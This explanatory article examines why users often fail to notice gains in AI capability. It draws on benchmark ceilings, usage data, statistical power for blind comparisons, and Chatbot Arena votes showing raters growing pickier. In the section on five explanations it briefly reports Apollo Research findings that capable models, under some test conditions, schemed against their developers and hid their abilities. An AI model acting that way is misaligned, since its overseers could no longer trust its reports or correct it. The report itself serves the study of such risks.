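# Measuring AI capability progress when users no longer notice improvement

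## What does it mean that AI progress has become hard to see?

Measuring AI progress means estimating what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on huge amounts of text. They can answer questions and write prose or computer code. With access to tools such as a web browser, they can also carry out longer jobs by themselves. ChatGPT and similar products combine a chat window and some surrounding software with one or more models. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments of about a word or less, and developers charge by the token. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

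A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it properly and gives it the right tools, whether or not its users ever ask for it. Researchers usually estimate capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When scores get close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer register improvement, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. The journalist Garrison Lovely gives an example in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. On a broad knowledge test called MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gained only a few points more. It could not have repeated the earlier 42-point jump because only 14 points were left.

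Most people judge a model by using it, and since late 2024 their judgments have repeatedly conflicted with benchmark scores.

### The "wall" debate of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. Journalists then repeatedly declared that AI had hit a wall. This matched an already common feeling that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4.

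On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. It beat the previous record by ten percentage points or more on many of the hardest benchmarks. Lovely (2025) argued in a TIME essay, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that AI was still progressing but most people could not see it. He cited a set of PhD-level science questions whose answers are hard to find with a search engine. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest of them. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts, and o3 improved on o1 three months later. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely wrote that most people would not notice the gains in science because they do not do graduate-level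 science, and they still saw chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry".

News coverage widened the gap. Many large news sites ignored o3. Lovely recounts in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that the day after the announcement, readers could find slowdown headlines in the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Lovely himself wrote in June 2024 that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, but later took it back.

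Nearly all of the essay's evidence consists of test scores. It originally cited a study in which materials scientists made more discoveries with AI, which would have shown an effect on real research, but MIT later disowned the study and TIME removed the reference. The closest remaining evidence of that kind was an experiment by METR, an evaluation group, which gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. With more time, the median expert did better, although the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts at eight hours.

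Gary Marcus (2025), the best-known sceptic, made a somewhat different claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He argued that pure scaling, training ever larger models on ever more data, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That can be true while scores keep climbing, since much of the gain in reasoning models came from longer thinking rather than size. Lovely and Marcus could therefore have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether AI had hit a wall.

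### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Disappointment set in within hours. On the prediction market Polymarket, the implied chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Two days after the launch, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was "just the latest incremental advance". He allowed that it was "not a terrible model" but found it barely better than Grok 4, a rival from the month before. He listed failures that earlier models had also shown, such as struggling with the rules of chess and making mistakes with images.

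In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a post restating his New Yorker article, Cal Newport argued that the big leaps up to GPT-4 came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Companies improved their models by making both the models and the body of text larger. After GPT-4 this brought diminishing returns, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model on particular kinds of task. Scores on specific benchmarks kept rising, he argued, but the broad leaps in practical usefulness stopped. The evidence on usefulness is weak. Newport quotes Marcus's impression that not many companies were saying 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. Altman, whose company sells the models, told journalists that business demand for them had doubled after the release.

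Users petitioned for the return of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had withdrawn. Marcus reported 3,000 signatures and Newport more than 4,000. OpenAI agreed within days.

The petition is weak evidence about capability. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so only about one in 175,000 signed. Many of the complaints in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had little to do with what the new model could do. OpenAI had removed the old models without warning, which disrupted people's work. A new automatic switch chose a model for each query, and some users suspected that it chose cheap ones. Others missed GPT-4o's manner; in one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user mourned its "warmth and understanding". People can have all these complaints and still get better answers from the new model. Blind tests, in which people compare answers without knowing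 which model wrote them, are a better way to find out whether the answers improved.

Lovely objected that reviewers were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas in 2023 people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on one composite of leading benchmarks (69 to 25). Frequent releases had split one large improvement into many small ones, and hardly anybody experiences the total. Lovely adds that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, and it would probably have seemed better earned.

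The impression also mattered outside the industry. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", by which he meant the warnings that AI would soon become dangerously powerful.

### The same view in 2026

Models have kept improving, but the view that they are already good enough has persisted. Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived* cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gain of 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) doubts that most people need such gains, or that a request for a taco recipe calls for a model that can settle conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He retells a case from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model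 to fix a small display fault. The model built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots, and then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

*You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model* (Alamo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave similar advice when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It recommended that customers start most coding and knowledge work with a lesser model, Claude Opus 5.5.

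Some users, however, still notice a lot of improvement. In January 2026 Simon Willison described the late-2025 models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, because a small improvement had taken them across an "invisible capability line" and they could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, complains that the same people respond to every release by saying that existing models are already smart enough. He can feel the difference between a smart model and a dumb one "almost minute-by-minute" as he works. Both use the models for programming, which may be why they notice more than someone who asks for recipes.

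### What the public thinks of the pace

Even if the public is bored with its chatbots, polls find that most US adults think AI is developing too quickly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September, 64% said that AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found similar results in February, with 63% saying too quickly, 2% too slowly, and 16% not sure.

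These answers do not contradict the users who see no improvement, because "too fast" is a judgment about whether the speed is welcome. People can form it from news about jobs or weapons without having compared two models. Many respondents are not regular users either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only about one adult in four uses chatbots daily. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring perceived speed. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but that answer also concerns AI in general.

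There is very little survey evidence on whether people who use AI products find new models better than old ones. AP-NORC reports no question about it. The belief that users no longer notice improvement therefore rests on petitions, Reddit threads and essays. The people who write these are not a random sample of users, so the share of users who feel this way is unknown.

### Five possible explanations

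Suppose that the feeling is nonetheless common. There are five plausible reasons for it, and they predict different things.

Capability growth may really have slowed, as Newport argues. If so, the slowdown should appear wherever models still have room to improve, including on hard benchmarks where scores are low and in the length of the jobs they can finish. Specialists should notice it as much as casual users do. The rising scores would have to be narrow or misleading, perhaps because companies train for the tests or the questions leaked into the training data, and the gains should shrink when researchers test the models on new tasks.

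Users may also miss improvement because models already handle most everyday tasks well, which leaves little room to improve. If an older model handles 97 of 100 ordinary requests well and a newer one handles 99, the newer model fails a third as often. But someone who sends twenty requests a week would go from one bad answer about every twelve days to one every five weeks, which is easy to miss. If this explanation is right, the gap between old and new models should be small on easy tasks and wide on hard ones. The same user should then notice the difference when moving to harder work, which is consistent with Willison's experience.

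Another possibility is that users cannot judge the harder answers. Marcus quotes the psychologist Jonathan Shedler, who reported that Grok's summary of one of his papers gave an effect size of .33 instead of .97. Few other readers would have caught the error. Marcus tells the story to show how bad the models are, but people who did not see the error will not notice its correction either. If this explanation is right, experts should notice gains that lay users miss, and mechanical checks, such as running code to see whether it works, should detect them too.

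Users' standards may have risen. If people have grown used to better answers, they will mark down answers that once pleased them, so they should judge an unchanged model more harshly over time. Their choices between two answers side by side should stay the same, because those don't depend on a remembered standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this explanation on blind votes and found support for it.

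Finally, the extra capability may be real and visible to users but worth little to them. Raffel compares language models to airliners. A supersonic jet would halve the time of an Atlantic crossing, and any passenger would notice, but the time saved has never justified the cost and noise, and after sixty years airliners still look much like the Boeing 747. If AI is similar, we would expect well-informed users to keep choosing cheaper models and to get little extra finished work or income from better ones. Goedecke disputes the premise that better models cost more. Users pay per token, so a model that costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth of the tokens solves the same problem for half the price. The investor and writer Azeem Azhar, quoted in Fast Company Middle East, thinks that nobody needs a Nobel scientist's intelligence to appeal a parking ticket. But he also expects people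 using cheap, adequate models to form habits that only frontier models can later satisfy. If so, the extra capability would become more valuable over time.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for one person. Someone may get email drafts that an older model would have written just as well, get legal advice they can't assess, and have no use for the model's mathematical ability. The explanations can also reinforce each other. Once all the leading models do well on easy requests, only hard requests tell them apart, and most users are least able to check the answers to those.

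How much each explanation contributes matters to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. A general slowdown would probably hold those abilities back too, but under the other four explanations they could keep growing while ordinary users noticed no change. Lovely expressed this fear in the TIME essay. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had just published evidence that the most capable models would, under some test conditions, scheme against their developers and hide what they could do. Users would not discover this through everyday requests such as asking for a recipe.

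## Why can a better model look no better on everyday tasks?

A formula from exam statistics shows how a large gain in ability can almost disappear on easy work. Test designers use it to relate a student's ability to the chance of a correct answer, and it can describe a model and a task in the same way:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the chance of success, and ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. As its ability increases beyond that point, p rises towards 100%, but more and more slowly.

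Suppose that three models have abilities of 3, 5 and 7, that an everyday task has difficulty 0, and that a hard task has difficulty 6. Their chances of success are then:

| Ability | One everyday task | One hard task | Twenty everyday steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 87% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 98% |

Moving from ability 5 to ability 7 raises the success rate by 0.6 percentage points on everyday tasks and 46 points on hard ones. Both are the same improvement in the formula, though, because the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal exp(ability − difficulty). Two extra units of ability therefore multiply the odds by about 7.4 whatever the task, and raise the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, by exactly two. On everyday tasks, the user sees this only as fewer failures, with 47 in a thousand at ability 3, 7 at ability 5 and 1 at ability 7.

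The last column of the table describes a job made of twenty everyday steps, all of which must succeed, so its chance of success is p to the power of twenty. A model would have an even chance of finishing a job of about 14 steps at ability 3, 103 steps at ability 5 and 760 steps at ability 7. Someone who asks single questions would hardly notice the later gains, but someone who hands over long jobs would find that many that used to fail now succeed. This could explain why Willison saw a small improvement in the coding models of late 2025 make them able to solve much harder problems.

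The example simplifies by assuming that steps fail independently and that the model never repairs a mistake. If failures cluster in the same few jobs, or the model checks its own work, it will finish more long jobs than the table suggests. The abilities are also invented, whereas researchers estimate real ones from results on many tests. Even then, a single number cannot describe a model that is good at law and bad at reading charts. Still, success does fall with difficulty in real use. Anthropic's January 2026 report covered a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million transcripts from its API. According to The Decoder's summary, Claude succeeded less often on more complex work. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, so the count would miss errors it could not recognise.

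Easy tasks and answers that users cannot check can hide progress. Users may also see too few answers to detect a small difference, or they may not be using the better model at all.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Most requests to chatbots are not for difficult mathematics or code. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small share. Their sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

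OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led in the middle of 2026. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, grew fastest and made up 7.8% of messages. Claude's users are more technical, but they also mostly want prose. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from ordinary chats and from Cowork, its product for longer jobs. Explanations came first at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

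Requests have even become slightly simpler as more people have started using Claude.ai. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic attributes part of the change to an influx of casual users and part to student holidays. A chatbot's average user can therefore have less reason to notice progress even while individual users take on harder work.

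These figures classify requests by topic and do not measure their difficulty. A request for guidance may concern a workout or a drug interaction, and the data do not show how often models get either right. OpenAI's figures also exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so they probably understate technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried. However, that count is cumulative, so it can never fall, and the newer kinds of task may be no harder than the earlier ones.

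Some users seem to choose a stronger model when the work is harder. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, Anthropic found that 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, then its most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. Programmers may have noticed that Opus did better. But Anthropic also suggests that students may have been saving their usage limits, so the difference is only weak evidence of what users can perceive.

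### Answers that users cannot check

In a 2025 post on GPT-5, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave two reasons why public votes no longer separate the best models. He wrote that models had become "too good for the typical user's use case", and he compared voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. He gave no data for either claim. The first, if true, would call for harder requests. The second would call for better judges, since more votes from the same kind of voter would not make up for poor judgment.

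How much a model seems to improve can depend on who judges it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts and lay people chose between excerpts by trained human writers and excerpts by AI. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, experts preferred the human writing for quality about 83% of the time, and lay judges 44%. After the researchers trained the models further on particular authors' books, the experts' preference for the human excerpts fell by 45 percentage points and the lay judges' by 13. The same improvement looked more than three times as large to the experts. The paper suggests that the extra training removed clichés and awkward or overly ornate phrasing, which only the experts had been using to tell the texts apart.

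The lay judges may have been right by their own standards. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Before the AI received extra training, the trained readers preferred human text, while the general readers clearly favoured the AI's for quality. The general readers hardly agreed with one another. On kappa, a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for quality, against 0.41 for the trained readers. The researchers had expected the general readers to disagree, because tastes in literature differ. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that lay readers mostly valued readability and rich language, while experts gave more weight to themes and expressive style. If a new model improves the themes of its stories, a reader who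 wants a clear, lively story may be right to see no improvement.

Taste is a weaker explanation when the answers are safety advice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to questions about abuse carried out through devices and online accounts. Experts had marked some answers as perfect and others as imperfect. Participants then rated how confident they would be in following each answer and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the perfect and imperfect answers. They did rate some chatbots higher than others, apparently for reasons other than the faults the experts had found. The study may have been too small to detect a weak relationship between the faults and the ratings, so it does not show that participants failed to notice the faults.

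Expertise in one field also doesn't help much in judging answers in another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts judged long research answers, saw where an AI judge disagreed, and could then keep or change their verdicts. They switched more often when the topic was only near their speciality than when it was within it. The exercise used just ten questions in each setting, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits ordinary experience, in which a doctor who asks a chatbot about tax law has to judge the answer as a layperson.

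### Differences too small for one person to detect

Even a user who judged every answer correctly would need many answers to detect a small improvement. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many for blind comparisons of two models' answers to the same prompt. Let δ be the share of choices that go to the better model, minus one half. The required number of judgments is then about

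n ≈ 2.63/δ²

The constant follows from two conventions. With n judgments, the standard error of the observed share (its typical random error) is 0.5/√n. Researchers usually count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. To pass that test 90% of the time, a real difference has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Setting δ equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives the formula.

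If people prefer the better model 70% of the time, 66 judgments are enough to detect the preference. The number rises to 263 at 60%, 731 at 56%, and about 6,600 at 52%, because halving the margin over 50% quadruples the judgments needed.

Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Most model pairs with at least 200 clear votes were easy to separate, and the median pair needed only 26 judgments. But 17.6% of pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, meaning that neither model won more than 60% of the votes. Lee writes that such pairs need at least 500 judgments, but by the paper's formula only pairs with margins below about 0.07 need that many. Close pairs were more common in code, where 41% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less even though voters could run the programs. These are best-case figures because Lee excluded ties, which don't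 show which model is better.

Concentrating judgments on a few kinds of prompt helps only if the improvement is concentrated there too. Lee proves that when a small advantage is spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the judgments among them does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to their frequency.

Comparing models is even harder outside such tests, where people normally see one answer from one model. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, or about 26 each. By the same statistical standards, a user who recognised every failure and kept a tally would need roughly 2,400 everyday tasks with each model to detect the improvement from ability 5 to ability 7. At 26 tasks a week, that would take about 90 weeks with each model. On the hard tasks, about 20 with each model would be enough. Almost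 nobody keeps such a tally, and developers replace their models much sooner than every 90 weeks.

For the same reason, failing to detect a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. If people really prefer the newer model 56% of the time, a test with 50 votes will miss the difference more than 85% of the time. Those inconclusive results would be as compatible with the real 56% as with equality. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a typical case, 150 participants rated three chatbots from different providers, and no difference was statistically significant. The largest gap was 0.70 points on the rating scale, but the study could reliably detect only gaps of 0.73 or more. The researchers rightly concluded that they could not rule out modest differences.

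To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough votes to rule out anything larger. If the limit is two percentage points either side of an even split, and the votes divide evenly, this takes about 2,400 votes. A user can truthfully report noticing no difference after an afternoon with a new model, but that is not nearly enough to show that there is none.

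### Old, free or badly configured models

Some people see no improvement because they have not used the improved model. When GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman disclosed that the share of free ChatGPT users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from less than 1% before the release to 7% after it, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Until August 2025, nearly all free users were judging AI progress without the kind of model that had produced most of the headline results since o1. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of users were on the free tier at the time.

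Paying users also vary widely in how much they use a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Among active Enterprise users, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, so they could not have noticed improvements in those features. However, OpenAI wants customers to use more of what it sells, and more reasoning tokens do not necessarily mean better answers.

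Similarly, in Anthropic's June 2026 data, Opus models handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Users' skill also matters. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users in the same country with the same model and kinds of task. The longer-term users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got poor results may have left.

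Researchers have the same problem, and it affects what everyone else reads about AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the models tested in 18,574 academic publications, dated January 2022 to April 2026, with the best model publicly available at the time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

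The size of the gap depends heavily on test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate because most papers do not report them. Among the 746 papers that report test dates and whose models have an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusually careful, so the gap for the whole literature could well lie between 3.52 points and the larger estimate.

Testing old models would do less harm if papers were clear about which models they tested and how. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a typical case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract then concludes that language models fail at diagnosis.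 Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a frontier model, so they cannot say how many findings would change.

### Does a gain that nobody notices matter?

If users cannot tell the difference between models, that may not be a problem. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), is sceptical of OpenAI's talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them. He says it sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks "clear product-market fit". He argues that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who open it a couple of times a week and cannot think of anything to ask it. For many everyday tasks he has a point. If a recipe comes out slightly wrong, the cook will taste the mistake and lose little. A user who pays extra to reduce such failures from seven in a thousand to one in a thousand has probably wasted the money.

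The argument fails when errors are rare but expensive. Suppose that about one message in fifty, or 26 a year for the average ChatGPT user, concerns something like a tax rule or a drug dose, and that a wrong answer costs $1,000. With a model at ability 5, the user would get a wrong answer about once every six years, at an average cost of $174 a year. At ability 7, it would happen once every 42 years and cost $24 a year. The better model saves this user $150 a year, but hardly anybody could learn that from their own experience. The dollar amounts are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a very low rate of serious errors falls further.

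The user may not recognise the error even when it happens. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants read medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated even the AI's low-accuracy answers as about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and were willing to act on them. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they do not make readers better at spotting the ones that remain. A patient who follows bad advice and recovers slowly may never link the slow recovery to the advice.

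This answer to Evans works only if the newer model makes fewer serious errors, which user satisfaction cannot establish. Somebody has to count the errors, using qualified judges or automatic checks, across far more cases than any one person will see.

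## Do people judge the same model more harshly over time?

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, and sometimes users have come to expect more, but the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary use. Separating them would require people to judge one unchanged model over many months without knowing which model it was. The voting site Chatbot Arena collected such data by accident. Chen and colleagues analysed the data in November 2026 and found that voters became much harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024.

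### Blind votes on unchanged models

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site's public log holds about 1.8 million votes cast after the "both are bad" button appeared at the end of April 2023.

Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models had fixed versions. These models were either dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, which a developer publishes as unchanging, or open-weight models, which anyone can download as a complete file. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that a developer could reassign to a newer model. That left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

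They then compared each pair with itself over time, using the regression

B = α + β × months + error

B is 1 if the voter chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and months are counted from 1 May 2023. Each pair has its own constant, α, which accounts for how good its two models are. The slope β therefore reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time.

The rejection rate, the share of "both are bad" votes, averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rate rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. One of the pairs was GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both among the strongest models of 2023.

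Extrapolating the monthly figure would be misleading. From May 2023 to August 2024, the rate for the same pairs rose 17.8 points, compared with the roughly 26 points that a steady rise of 1.71 points a month would have produced. The estimate mostly reflects 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rate rose 1.10 points a month.

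### Why the ranking can stay the same

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities a and b, and has an acceptance threshold r. The voter calls both answers bad if

max(a, b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose that the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking that the first is better. "Both are bad" is therefore an absolute verdict, and a choice between the two answers is a relative one.

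The votes are consistent with this. Decisive votes, in which one answer won, fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties barely changed. The researchers identified the stronger model in each pair from its wins and losses against all opponents. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved towards one half. In 2024 that share had no trend (0.00 points a month), while the rejection rate rose by about 14 points.

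The evidence for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share at first fell by as much as 9.4 points, then partly recovered by December. The votes in those months were few and covered a small set of early models, so the fall may mean little. But the claim that the ranking held steady is based on data from late 2023 onwards.

### Adaptation-level theory

A psychological theory from the 1940s predicts this combination of results. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory holds that people judge a thing against a reference level formed by their past experience of similar things. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, writes the idea as

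J = k × (S − S̄)

where J is the judgment, S is the thing judged, S̄ is the average of what the person has experienced, and k is a constant that fits the result to the rating scale. If S stays the same while S̄ rises, J falls. An unchanged chatbot therefore looks worse as the chatbots around it improve. The difference between two judgments, however, is k × (S₁ − S₂). The average cancels out, so a comparison between two models should survive any change in expectations.

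The formula also allows a whole technology to improve without pleasing anyone more, because J stays the same if S and S̄ rise together. Psychologists call this a hedonic treadmill, and Chen and colleagues found something very like it on Arena. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who remembers how satisfied they were in 2023, but not what the answers were like, could easily conclude that nothing had improved.

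People don't always adapt so completely. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* notes that unemployment and marriage can change people's well-being permanently. The near-perfect balance on Arena may be a coincidence of that period, since the theory doesn't require expectations to rise exactly as fast as quality.

Research on computer speech offers a close parallel. In *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), listeners rated speech systems from a 2013 contest alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower on a five-point scale than they had in 2013. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) collected new ratings of systems from many past contests and found that they correlated strongly with the original scores. Ratings of old systems can evidently change while their ranking stays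 largely the same.

The cause may differ, though. Listeners in the 2022 experiment heard the old and modern systems in the same test, so they may have rated the old ones lower because of the direct contrast. Chen and colleagues found no such effect on Arena, where voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. That fits a reference level that moves slowly, over many experiences.

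### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Harder questions from visitors seem to explain little of the rise. The log does not contain the prompts themselves, but it records their language, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven labels for things like complexity and specialist knowledge. Controlling for these reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

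Unrecorded features of the prompts could still explain some of the rise. By one standard calculation, they could explain all of it only if a complete description of the prompts accounted for about 23% of the variation in votes, and the recorded features account for about 2%. A better test would use identical prompts. Among prompts flagged in the log as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were so few votes on them that the margin of error includes zero.

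The companies that host the models might have changed how they ran them. Even a fixed version can give different answers if its host edits the hidden instructions sent with every prompt, or compresses the model to save money. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next tokens. In just over four months they detected 37 probable changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none in 19 models hosted by OpenAI. Their method cannot show whether a change made the answers worse.

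Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on models that were less likely to have changed. The strictest groups contained only models whose answers stayed about the same length, since new instructions often make answers longer or shorter. The last column below shows the monthly rise divided by the average rejection rate.

| Votes included | Average rejection rate | Rise per month (points) | Rise relative to the average |
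|---|---|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10.0% |
| Easy English prompts | 14.7% | 1.30 | 8.8% |
| Open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9.1% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 13.0% | 1.41 | 10.8% |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 9.7% |
| Dated snapshots with stable answer length | 10.8% | 0.97 | 9.0% |

Rejection rates rose by nearly the same proportion in every group, which would be unlikely if scattered changes by different hosts had caused the rise. The rise in percentage points is smallest in the strictest group, which might suggest that altered hosting explains part of it, but voters rejected those models less often to begin with.

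The site's programmers also edited the voting page 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. Between edits, the rejection rate still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on which edits the researchers counted. Jumps at the eleven substantial edits were no larger on average than jumps on arbitrary dates.

The arrival of fussier voters does not seem to explain the whole rise, because returning voters also became harsher. The log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address. Among the 24,508 addresses that appeared over at least a month, votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When votes on the same pair came from the same address more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they cast their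 first recorded vote, perhaps because they had formed expectations by using chatbots elsewhere.

A family or an office can share an address, and a regular voter whose address changes will look like a newcomer. Some of the harshness within an address could therefore come from different people using it, and some of the harsher newcomers may be regular voters. It would take a lot of such mixing to create both trends, but we cannot rule it out from the log.

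### Higher standards or closer scrutiny

We cannot tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or noticed more flaws. In the threshold model, a voter rejects more answers if r rises, but also if closer reading lowers the quality that the voter perceives. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming "pickier". In July 2023, when users were complaining about GPT-4, Willison thought that people were noticing more of its flaws because the novelty had worn off. Voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month, but experience could just as easily have raised their standards as made them read more closely.

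Whether standards or scrutiny rose matters for judging progress. Higher standards would mean that voters in 2023 were right to be satisfied by the standards they held then, while closer scrutiny would mean that some of them were satisfied with answers whose faults they had missed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting known errors in saved answers and checking whether people become better at finding them.

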